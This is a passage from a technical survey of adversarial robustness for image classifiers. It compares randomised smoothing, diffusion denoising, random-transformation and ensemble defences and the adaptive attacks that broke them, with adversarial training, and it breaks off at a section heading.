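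The range of noise levels used to train the denoiser also matters. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured how often an ordinary classifier recognised the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. This may explain why diffusion models beat the earlier denoisers, which were trained on a single level.

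Running the diffusion model once usually worked better than the standard chain of many small steps. Each step in that chain adds fresh noise, and the model can replace lost detail with invented detail. A multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did better still. At σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% with one classifier and from 50.8% to 54.0% with another, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy. *DiffSmooth* (2023) instead classifies several slightly noisy versions of each denoised image and combines the results. The extra runs are of the classifier, which needs much less computation than the diffusion model.

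Even with a single denoising step, certification is slow. The CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on an older consumer card. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of copies to 10,000 and reported a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Certifying one photograph would take about four hours if that is the time for each noisy copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch.

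No method leads at every radius on CIFAR-10 either. Among the results discussed by Salman and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues, the highest certified accuracies are 81% at radius 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5, 52.4% at 0.75 and 40% at 1.0. Only the figure at 0.5 comes from the diffusion version. Carlini and colleagues report less than 81% for Salman and colleagues, probably because their comparison covers only three noise levels and omits σ = 0.12. These figures date from 2022 or earlier and may have been surpassed since.

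### A different noise level for each image

No single noise level σ works best at both small and large radii, and the best level also varies from image to image. But a defender can't simply choose σ separately for each input, because an attacker's perturbation might change the choice. The proof assumes that the noise has the same spread around the original and perturbed inputs, so it fails if σ differs between them.

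Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate still holds if σ stays constant within the certified region. They enforce this by smoothing twice. One smoothed network selects σ from a short list, with a certified radius for that selection, and a second classifies the image at that σ, with its own certified radius. The final label takes the smaller radius, so if σ is certified to 0.8 and the label to 1.1, the final radius is 0.8. Each certificate gets half of the permitted failure probability.

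On CIFAR-10, certification with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1, an increase of 60%. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.3%, compared with 39.2% for Multiscale, the best earlier method of this kind. The paper's reported improvement of 15.6% is relative; the difference is 6.1 percentage points.

Fixed noise levels still do well on ImageNet. In the same paper's tests, certified accuracy in per cent was:

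| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

For any one of these radii, a well-chosen fixed σ beats dual smoothing, even though the fixed versions were not fine-tuned. Dual smoothing is useful when one system has to cover several radii, because a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0 and a fixed σ of 1.0 loses 18 points of clean accuracy.

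### Cheaper certificates

Other work tries to avoid running the network on thousands of noisy copies. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, runs the network on the original image and uses its derivatives to estimate how Gaussian noise would spread through it. It converts this estimate into a Dirichlet distribution, a simple distribution over class probabilities. It then draws samples from that distribution, which takes far less computation than running the network again, and calculates a lower confidence bound from them. Lin and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 494 times on two small devices, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

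Lin and colleagues also report stronger certified robustness than ordinary smoothing, without noise training. This result calls for caution because the confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but the distribution itself is an approximation. It treats part of the network as linear around the image, which is accurate for small noise, but smoothing uses large noise. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the certificate, which can also be checked directly. For a given network and σ, the true probability pA is fixed, and 100,000 noisy copies of the image are enough to estimate it closely. If the fast method gives a lower bound clearly above that estimate for the same network and σ, the bound is wrong.

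As a shortcut, *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a model to predict the outcome of the vote. Depending on the network and noise level, it overestimated the radius computed by sampling for 19% to 23% of CIFAR-10 test images, by 27% to 37% on average. Lin and colleagues note that this approach has no formal guarantee. It may help estimate a model's robustness quickly, but not certify individual images.

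### Clean accuracy

Stronger classifiers have reduced the loss of clean accuracy without removing it. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate without smoothing, 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. Their CIFAR-10 classifier falls from 97.9% to 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5% at the same noise levels. Certifying anything at radius 1.0 requires more noise than σ = 0.25, and at σ = 0.5 accuracy falls by about 11 points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-10.

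### Why ℓ∞ is difficult in high dimension

A perturbation that changes each of d values by at most ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. Using this conversion, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, compared with 63.8% for the best competing method they list. They also certified 24% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which is enough to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 because that budget requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

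The conversion requires a much larger ℓ2 radius for larger images. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so covering 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. The results above stop at σ = 1.0, where the diffusion version certifies 13.1% at radius 3.0.

No calculation that uses only Gaussian noise and the class probabilities can improve the conversion. An attacker who changes every value by ε moves along the diagonal of the pixel space. The certificate's worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to that diagonal, where the smoothed label changes as soon as ε exceeds R/√d.

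Three papers from 2020 ask whether another kind of noise would do better:

- Yang and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, consider certificates that use only the label probabilities under noise. They show that in high dimension no such method can give useful certified accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d.
- Blum and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. For at least 99% of pixels, the mean square of the noise must then grow in proportion to dε².
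- Kumar and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, study a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each value. The largest ℓ∞ radius again shrinks as 1/√d, so Gaussian noise already has the best possible dependence on dimension within that class.

These theorems limit what one can prove from votes under noise. They don't rule out robust ℓ∞ classifiers or proofs that use the network's internal structure. They also don't show that every large image becomes unrecognisable. If an image is enlarged by repeating each pixel in a 2 × 2 block, √d and the required noise both double, but averaging each block brings the noise back to its original level. The difficulty is greatest when the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs.

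The theorems still apply to the newer methods in this section. Adversarial training and denoising raise pA but don't change the formula that converts it into a radius. Dual smoothing varies σ between images but uses ordinary Gaussian smoothing within each certified region. A method has to use more information to get around the limits. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022), for example, also measures the class probabilities under a second noise distribution. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the base classifier, the certified ℓ2 radius can grow as √d, which would cancel the penalty. Because the result requires those assumptions, it doesn't contradict a theorem about all base classifiers.

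### The dispute over average certified radius

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using it.

Their simplest example has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right half the time. The other gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its vote is always right. Their average certified radii depend on the number of noisy copies:

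| Noisy copies per image | Always returns one class | Correct on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

From 200 copies upwards, the useless classifier always wins. At the standard 100,000 copies, it scores about 1.9, while the other can't exceed 1.28.

The cause is that Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. At σ = 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much radius as raising it from zero to 0.76 on a hard one. An improvement that leaves pA below one half adds no radius. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods behind recent ACR gains had lowered pA on hard CIFAR-10 images compared with plain noise training. Plain noise training had the highest clean accuracy, and the newer methods did better only at larger radii.

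To test their explanation, Sun and colleagues changed plain noise training to drop hard images partway through, show easy images more often and push the easy images' pA closer to 1. This gave the highest ACR reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. They also reviewed ten papers that customised the base model and claimed a new best result. Seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

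They propose reporting the distribution of pA over the test images instead. For a single model, this distribution gives the certified accuracy at every radius. At σ = 0.5, for example, a correctly labelled image can be certified at radius 0.5 if its pA is above 0.841. The distribution also shows how many images have a pA below one half, and it doesn't depend on the ceiling set by the number of samples. This criticism applies less to Salman and colleagues' table because it reports certified accuracy at each radius, though choosing a different model for each radius hides the accuracy that any one model loses at other radii.

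### When a certificate is false

Rounding can make a certificate false, as Voráček and Hein showed with classifiers built to exploit it. In one of their tests, sampling certified a radius of 3.8 around a CIFAR-10 image. Raising 512 of the image's 3,072 values by one brightness step, a distance of less than 0.09, reduced the share of noisy copies with the certified label from nearly 100% to at most 20%.

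The proof relies on heavy overlap between the noisy copies of two similar images. After rounding, a small share of the possible results for one pixel value can't come from the neighbouring value. If that share is 1% per value, the chance that a noisy copy could have come from either image is about 1 in 5 million across half of a CIFAR-10 image. The corrected procedure that Voráček and Hein recommend works for inputs with a fixed set of possible values, such as digital images, and assumes only a source of fair random bits.

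*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also describes rounding attacks on other certified methods. As a remedy, it proposes interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each rounded result, and demonstrates it on linear models and exact certificates. Its experiments on randomised smoothing do not examine how the attack's success relates to the failures that α already permits.

Discarding noisy copies on which the classifier has low confidence can cause larger errors, though it may seem harmless. If a system keeps one copy in ten and 90% of those are labelled "frog", only 9% of all noisy copies are both kept and labelled "frog". Putting 0.9 into the usual formula is wrong because a perturbation can also change which copies the system keeps.

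*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an exact example with a single input value and σ = 1. The classifier keeps a noisy value only if it is below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the kept copies. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority label changes at zero, 0.1 away.

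Counting rejected copies in the total fixes this error. Label 0 then has probability 0.184 and label 1 has 0.136, and the formula that uses both probabilities gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The vote stays the same, and the fix requires no extra runs of the network. The usual formula remains valid if the kept region is convex. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the claimed radii of AuditVotes, a released system with a confidence filter, so the error occurs outside artificial examples too.

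### Which version to compare with

A fair comparison today should include both the plain 2019 method and a tuned one. The plain method has few settings to adjust, and it should use the same network and training data as the new defence. But it is too easy to beat to be the only baseline. A new method that certified 60% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 would be 11 points ahead of the plain method and 11 points behind the diffusion version.

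The tuned baseline should use resources similar to the new defence's. Salman and colleagues' method is the natural baseline for a modest network trained from scratch. A defence built on a large pre-trained classifier or an image generator should be compared with the diffusion version, preferably using the same classifier. Comparing a large pre-trained system only with the 2019 ResNet-50 would understate what smoothing can achieve with a better classifier.

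Researchers should also rerun the baseline instead of copying its published figure. Carlini and colleagues report 63.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 for their version without fine-tuning. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* gives 57.0% for the same method at σ = 0.25, using 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000. The smaller sample probably explains only part of the six-point difference, which is as large as many claimed improvements.

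## Random transformations, filters and ensembles compared with smoothing

Like Gaussian smoothing, many other defences disturb the image or average several predictions so that a finely tuned perturbation loses its effect. They use JPEG compression, random resizing, long chains of image edits or several networks, either instead of Gaussian noise or alongside it. None of the defences below comes with a certificate, and in nearly every case stronger attacks later removed most of the reported robustness.

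Athalye and colleagues re-tested filters and random resizing in 2018, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tested thirteen newer defences in 2020. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) studied random chains of edits. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) attacked a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed three months earlier in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024).

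The table gives accuracy in per cent under the earlier attack and under the stronger one. Budgets are in ℓ∞ except in the first row, and 0.031 is about 8/255. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Defence | Data and budget | Earlier attack | Stronger attack | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, total variation minimisation and similar filters | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.01 | Over 60 (best filters) | 0 | Athalye and colleagues |
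| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 | Athalye and colleagues |
| BaRT (random chains of edits) | Imagenette, 16/255 | 52.3 | 25.2 | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| Tuned random chains | Imagenette, 16/255 | 70.8 | 6.3 | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| Tuned random chains | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33.8 | 29.9 | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| Mixup Inference (blends in other images) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57 | 43.9 | *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* |
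| ME-Net (drops pixels and refills them) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35 | 15 | *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* |
| Error-correcting ensemble | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57 | Under 5 | *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* |
| Diversity-trained ensemble | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 | *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 61.8 | 11 | Zhang and colleagues |
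| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 47.9 | 14 | Zhang and colleagues |

### Filters and random resizing

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing in 2017. It reduces the number of colour levels, smooths the image slightly, and flags the input if the network's prediction changes much between the original and squeezed versions. Later that year, He and colleagues showed that an adaptive attacker could get past feature squeezing with small perturbations. More broadly, they found that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. Athalye and colleagues cite their paper for the rule that an ensemble of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

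Guo and colleagues (2018) tested five transformations on ImageNet. The three simple ones were cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and bit-depth reduction, which rounds colours to fewer levels. The other two were total variation minimisation, which drops random pixels and fills the gaps so that the image varies as little as possible, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues' white-box attacks on these defences failed, and they thought it crucial that the attacker could not see the random choices.

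The attacks of Athalye and colleagues needed only the two techniques from the earlier section on attacks. They used BPDA for JPEG and bit-depth reduction, EOT for cropping, and both for total variation minimisation and quilting. Every targeted attack succeeded. (Quilting may hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the process works.)

Rounding can help an attacker. With eight colour levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 brightness steps apart, so a one-step change that crosses a rounding threshold becomes a change of about 36. Gaussian noise never enlarges the difference between two images in this way, because it adds noise from the same distribution to both.

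Random resizing and padding, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2018, scales a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, giving 12,528 possible outcomes. Xie and colleagues attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. Their attack had overfitted to that set, but they dismissed an attack over many more outcomes as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues avoided having to cover every outcome at every step by sampling from the whole distribution with EOT. This reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

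### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues (2019) went further with the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT. It picks image edits at random from a large pool, applies them in random order, and takes a vote over several copies edited this way. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences. Sitawarin and colleagues' version has a pool of 33 edits, including seven kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, colour changes, lossy compression, rotations and other geometric changes. BaRT is therefore close to randomised smoothing with many more kinds of disturbance.

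A defence that chains different random transformations in random order loses smoothing's certificate, because another transformation may come before the Gaussian noise and enlarge the attacker's perturbation. If the noise always came first, every later transformation would count as part of the base classifier and smoothing's proof would still apply.

BaRT's original evaluation used BPDA, with small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues re-implemented the defence because its designers could not release their code. They compared three attacks that obtained gradients in different ways, all averaging over the defence's randomness. The table shows the remaining accuracy on Imagenette under each attack, in per cent.

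| Source of the attacker's gradients | Nearly all BaRT edits | Differentiable edits only |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Treating every edit as if it changed nothing | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2 | 26.1 |

Using the imitation networks worked less well than ignoring the edits. One reason is that each of their output pixels depended only on input pixels within a distance of about 11 pixels, while a crop can move a pixel much further across a 224 × 224 image. Errors also build up along the chain.

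In the last row, where the attack used the best gradients available, accuracy was about the same with and without the non-differentiable edits. This suggests that the edits contributed little real robustness.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to give the idea its best chance. They kept only differentiable edits, used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly each one applied, and designed a new attack. It differs from ordinary EOT in three ways:

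- It averages the network's raw class scores over the random draws before it calculates the loss.
- It gives more weight to gradients that travel through the network's shortcut connections, which vary less between draws.
- It combines several running averages of past gradients, so that one noisy estimate has less influence on the next step.

The loss in the first change is applied after averaging, as in Salman and colleagues' attack on the vote. On Imagenette, accuracy was 70.8% under ordinary EOT and 6.3% under the full attack. It was 23% with the running averages but not the new loss, and 51% with the new loss and the shortcut weighting but no running averages. The attack's progress levelled off only after more than a thousand steps.

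AutoAttack, which many papers treat as the standard test, left the same defence with 85.5% accuracy even with EOT. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, but a random classifier may have made that error only because of an unlucky draw.

The new attack had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%. The ordinary attack had therefore been nearly adequate, and the defence seems to have some real effect on small images, though 29.9% is still an upper bound on its accuracy under attack.

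### Blending and masking

Mixup Inference resembles smoothing but alters the input by blending it with other photographs. It makes 15 blends, each 60% the input and 40% a randomly chosen image that the network assigns to a different class, and averages the network's scores. The adversarially trained base network had 42.5% robust accuracy by itself. The defence's designers reported about 57% with Mixup Inference under their adaptive attack, which ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations.

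Averaging the results of failed attacks seldom produces an effective attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* instead ran 50 steps of PGD through the whole blending process, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The apparent gain from blending fell from about 14.5 points to 1.4. The attack was fairly short, and more steps or repetitions might have removed the remaining gain.

ME-Net deletes a random share of the pixels and reconstructs the image by treating it as a matrix with missing entries. The original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions at each step. An attack that averaged over 40 random deletions per step reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. A second experiment removed the preprocessing and attacked the trained network directly, and accuracy did not fall below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from training on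 damaged images, much as it does in noise training, rather than from random deletion at prediction time.

Adding a defence of this kind to adversarial training can leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net fell from 50% to 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network reaches over 40% without ME-Net. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, shows the same pattern. Athalye and colleagues reduced its adversarially trained version from 80% to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. In both cases, the attack used during training was too weak against the defended network, so training did not make the network resistant to stronger attacks.

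### Noise as an alarm

Gaussian noise can also be used to detect adversarial examples. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth and colleagues (2019) compared a network's class scores on an image with its scores on noisy copies, expecting the scores to change much more if the image was adversarial. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The test detects two traits of examples made by existing attacks. Attacks that minimise the perturbation stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. PGD goes further past the boundary but produces unnaturally high confidence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* avoided both traits by choosing a natural image of another class and searching for a perturbation that reproduced that image's scores. The test detected 17% of these examples. When the attack also matched the scores averaged over noisy copies,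 the test detected none of the examples, and all of them fooled the classifier.

EOT was not enough in the original evaluation because it averaged the wrong objective. With noise added, the attacker had to satisfy another condition, but a suitable image could do so.

### Ensembles of networks

An ensemble averages or votes over the predictions of several networks instead of one network's predictions on several noisy copies of the input. The hope is that a perturbation that fools one network will not fool the others.

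Verma and Swami (2019) trained networks on different yes-or-no questions about the classes and matched their combined answers to an error-correcting code. In one test, the ensemble kept almost 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image a uniform grey, so no ten-class classifier should do much better than 10%. The attack failed because the implementation applied functions that almost cancelled out but made the gradients numerically unstable. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, removing these functions and changing the loss reduced accuracy to below 20% at a budget of 0.031. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with several restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

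Pang and colleagues (2019) added a training term that rewards the networks in an ensemble for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Their design does not hide gradients, but they tested it with attacks of only ten steps. Making each step three times as large reduced accuracy from 48.4% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

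A third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of only 0.031.

An ensemble's vote over networks has no certificate like the one for smoothing's vote over noisy copies of an input. Nothing limits how quickly an ordinary network's answer can change with its input, so a perturbation within the attack budget can switch every member of the ensemble to the wrong label.

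Ensembles may still have some use. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, agree that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but report that error-correcting ensembles do better than ordinary ones and that adversarial training designed for them improves robustness further.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

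Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined most of these ideas in one classifier. The input stage makes four versions of a CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each, enlarges the smaller ones to full size, and adds noise again. It also shifts the versions by up to three pixels and slightly changes their contrast and colour. The network receives all four as a single input with 12 channels instead of three. Unlike randomised smoothing, the classifier does not take a vote over many noisy copies.

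The next stage uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final layer usually left the earlier layers' predictions intact. When the network misclassified an attacked image of a dog as a car, most of the layer classifiers still labelled it a dog. Combining their predictions should then restore the right label.

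A plain average would let one overconfident layer decide the result, so they designed a rule called CrossMax. It has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that its favourite class scores zero.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median of the layers' scores, or the third-highest when the layers differ in quality.

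Suppose three layers score "frog" and "truck" as (5, 3), (4, 1) and (2, 12), and an attack has corrupted the third. The average scores are 3.7 for "frog" and 5.3 for "truck", so averaging would return "truck". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−10, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are already zero. The medians are 0 for "frog" and −2 for "truck", so CrossMax returns "frog".

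On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for random classifiers was 41.4% with the multi-resolution input alone and 53.1% with the layers combined. An ensemble of three such models reached 71.9%, close to the 73.7% achieved by the best adversarially trained model on the public leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the combined system reached 48.2%, compared with 42.7% for the top leaderboard model. None of the multi-resolution models used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 71.9% is uncertain by about eight points either way.

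### How the attack worked

Zhang and colleagues trained a single model with the published code, because the larger models and their training code were not public. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. The original attack also passed only 60% of a unit test that plants adversarial examples for it to find.

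Their own attack added one technique at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 100 test images, taken from the first version of the paper. Brackets show the drop in percentage points at each step.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 (7.8 below AutoAttack) | 34.6 (13.3 below AutoAttack) |
| + transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6 (21.4) | 22.2 (12.4) |
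| + EOT | 27.5 (5.1) | 19.5 (2.7) |
| + fine-tuning on the full defence | 19.8 (7.7) | 12.5 (7.0) |
| + restarts, first version (over budget) | 3.5 (16.3) | 0.3 (12.2) |
| Full attack, corrected | 11 | 14 |

Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because 500 steps average out much of the randomness. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain before the restarts came from replacing CrossMax with an ordinary average while the attack searched for a perturbation. The resulting images also fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had been blocking the gradient more than removing adversarial examples. EOT contributed comparatively little at this point. Fine-tuning then ran a few more steps against the full defence, starting from images already close to the boundary. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein independently described a similar transfer attack in a public comment.

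*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), by the defence's first author, traces an error in the restarts to the starting point of each round. PGD kept every round within 8/255 of its own starting image, but that image was the perturbed output of the previous round, not the original photograph, so the limit on the total change grew with each round. Fort measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255, which is enough to obscure the original image.

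Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected the attack, which gave final accuracies of 11% and 14%. These are higher than the near-zero accuracy claimed earlier, but the defence still lost more than two thirds of its reported robust accuracy on both datasets. The 11% on CIFAR-10 is also below the 24% that Salman and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius covering the same budget.

The step-by-step figures before the restarts are best read as approximate. The corrected CIFAR-100 result is slightly higher than the 12.5% the first version gave before any restarts, but with 100 test images, sampling error alone could explain the difference.

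Fort also argues that the attacked model was a weak demonstration version. His adaptive attack, with perturbations of at most 8/255, left a stronger model that combined 54 layers with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls the figure preliminary, and a better attack could lower it. It is already less than half of the 46% to 48% that the paper had claimed for its CIFAR-100 models with combined layers.

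### Why interpretable gradients did not prove robustness

The defence had seemed more credible than most because people could interpret the changes that attacks made to images. Changes that raise an ordinary network's score for "cat" usually look like grain. Against this defence, they resembled the target class, even when the attack started from a blank image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model whose adversarial attacks typically look interpretable to people will also be robust.

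Adversarially trained networks have interpretable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in classifiers with randomised smoothing. Their result supports the claim that robust classifiers tend to have interpretable gradients, but the argument for the new defence depends on the converse, that classifiers with interpretable gradients are robust.

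The smoothing result suggests another explanation for the images. The multi-resolution defence trains on noisy and blurred copies, and training with noise makes a network rely less on fine detail. This could remove the grainy look from its gradients while leaving the network easy to fool at 8/255. Gao and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers are not especially robust to attacks of that size on ImageNet either.

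Drawing a cat on a blank image also differs from an attack in scale. It takes large changes, with no limit on their size, and shows that the gradient is useful over long distances. An attack at 8/255 has to make progress in a tiny region, where the noise and CrossMax had made the loss jagged. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model had very little robustness even though its gradients were highly interpretable.

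Interpretable gradients do not guarantee robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), ME-Net's base classifier had highly interpretable gradients without any adversarial training, yet an attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to roughly 10%. The paper did count interpretability in favour of another defence, a set of adversarially trained detectors that kept 37% accuracy under attack. But it also relied on the simplicity of that design and on the fact that more attack steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one point.

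Fort raises a different objection, that some successful attacks within 8/255 may change what the picture shows. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model had. If people agree with the new label, the image is arguably no longer an adversarial example, and robust accuracy understates how well the model does. But two selected images and a restricted list of answers aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require showing people a random sample of the successful attacks, with every class available as an answer.

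## Adversarial training and diffusion purification compared with smoothing

Adversarial training has a better record than the defences in the last section. Attackers have been trying to break it since 2018, but its measured accuracy has barely changed. Diffusion purification is closely related to smoothing, since it adds Gaussian noise to an image and then removes the noise with an image generator. It has held up less well than adversarial training, and better attacks have cut its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 from over 70% to about 46%.

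### Training against the worst case

Noise training minimises the average loss over random noise. Adversarial training minimises the largest loss that an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

No one can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so the trainer runs an attack and uses whatever it finds. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, use a typical loop, which repeats three steps for each batch of training images:

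1. Run ten steps of PGD on the current network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, to get a perturbed copy of each image.
2. Combine the perturbed copies with the clean images, keeping the correct labels.
3. Update the network to reduce its loss on the combined batch.

Old perturbations become less effective as the network changes, so the training loop has to find new ones every time. This takes about 12 gradient calculations per training image, compared with one for noise training. Replacing the ten PGD steps with a single FGSM step avoids most of these calculations. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists 43.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a small network trained with FGSM, and 44.0% for the larger network that Madry and colleagues trained with PGD in 2018.

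### Why the results have held up

Adversarial training changes only the network's parameters. The trained classifier is deterministic and differentiable, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient without EOT or BPDA.

Independent tests agree closely with the published figures. In late 2020, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a reported robust accuracy of 65.87%, and the leaderboard's run of AutoAttack gave 65.88%. For the four other entries with both figures, the gap was at most 0.06 points. Other kinds of defence on the list did far worse. One that constrained the network's hidden features scored 0.28%, and one that penalised its sensitivity to the input scored 0.26%.

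The leaderboard accompanying *RobustBench* accepts only certain kinds of model, because AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a defence that only obscures gradients. The paper therefore invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks.

Adding attack steps or restarts also makes little difference. One adversarially trained network in Meymani and Razavi-Far's study kept 54.8% accuracy after 10 PGD steps and 54.6% after 50, and restarting a 100-step attack three times still left 54.6%. Accuracy that levels off like this can mean that the attack is stuck, but that is less likely when its gradients are exact.

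### Current accuracy

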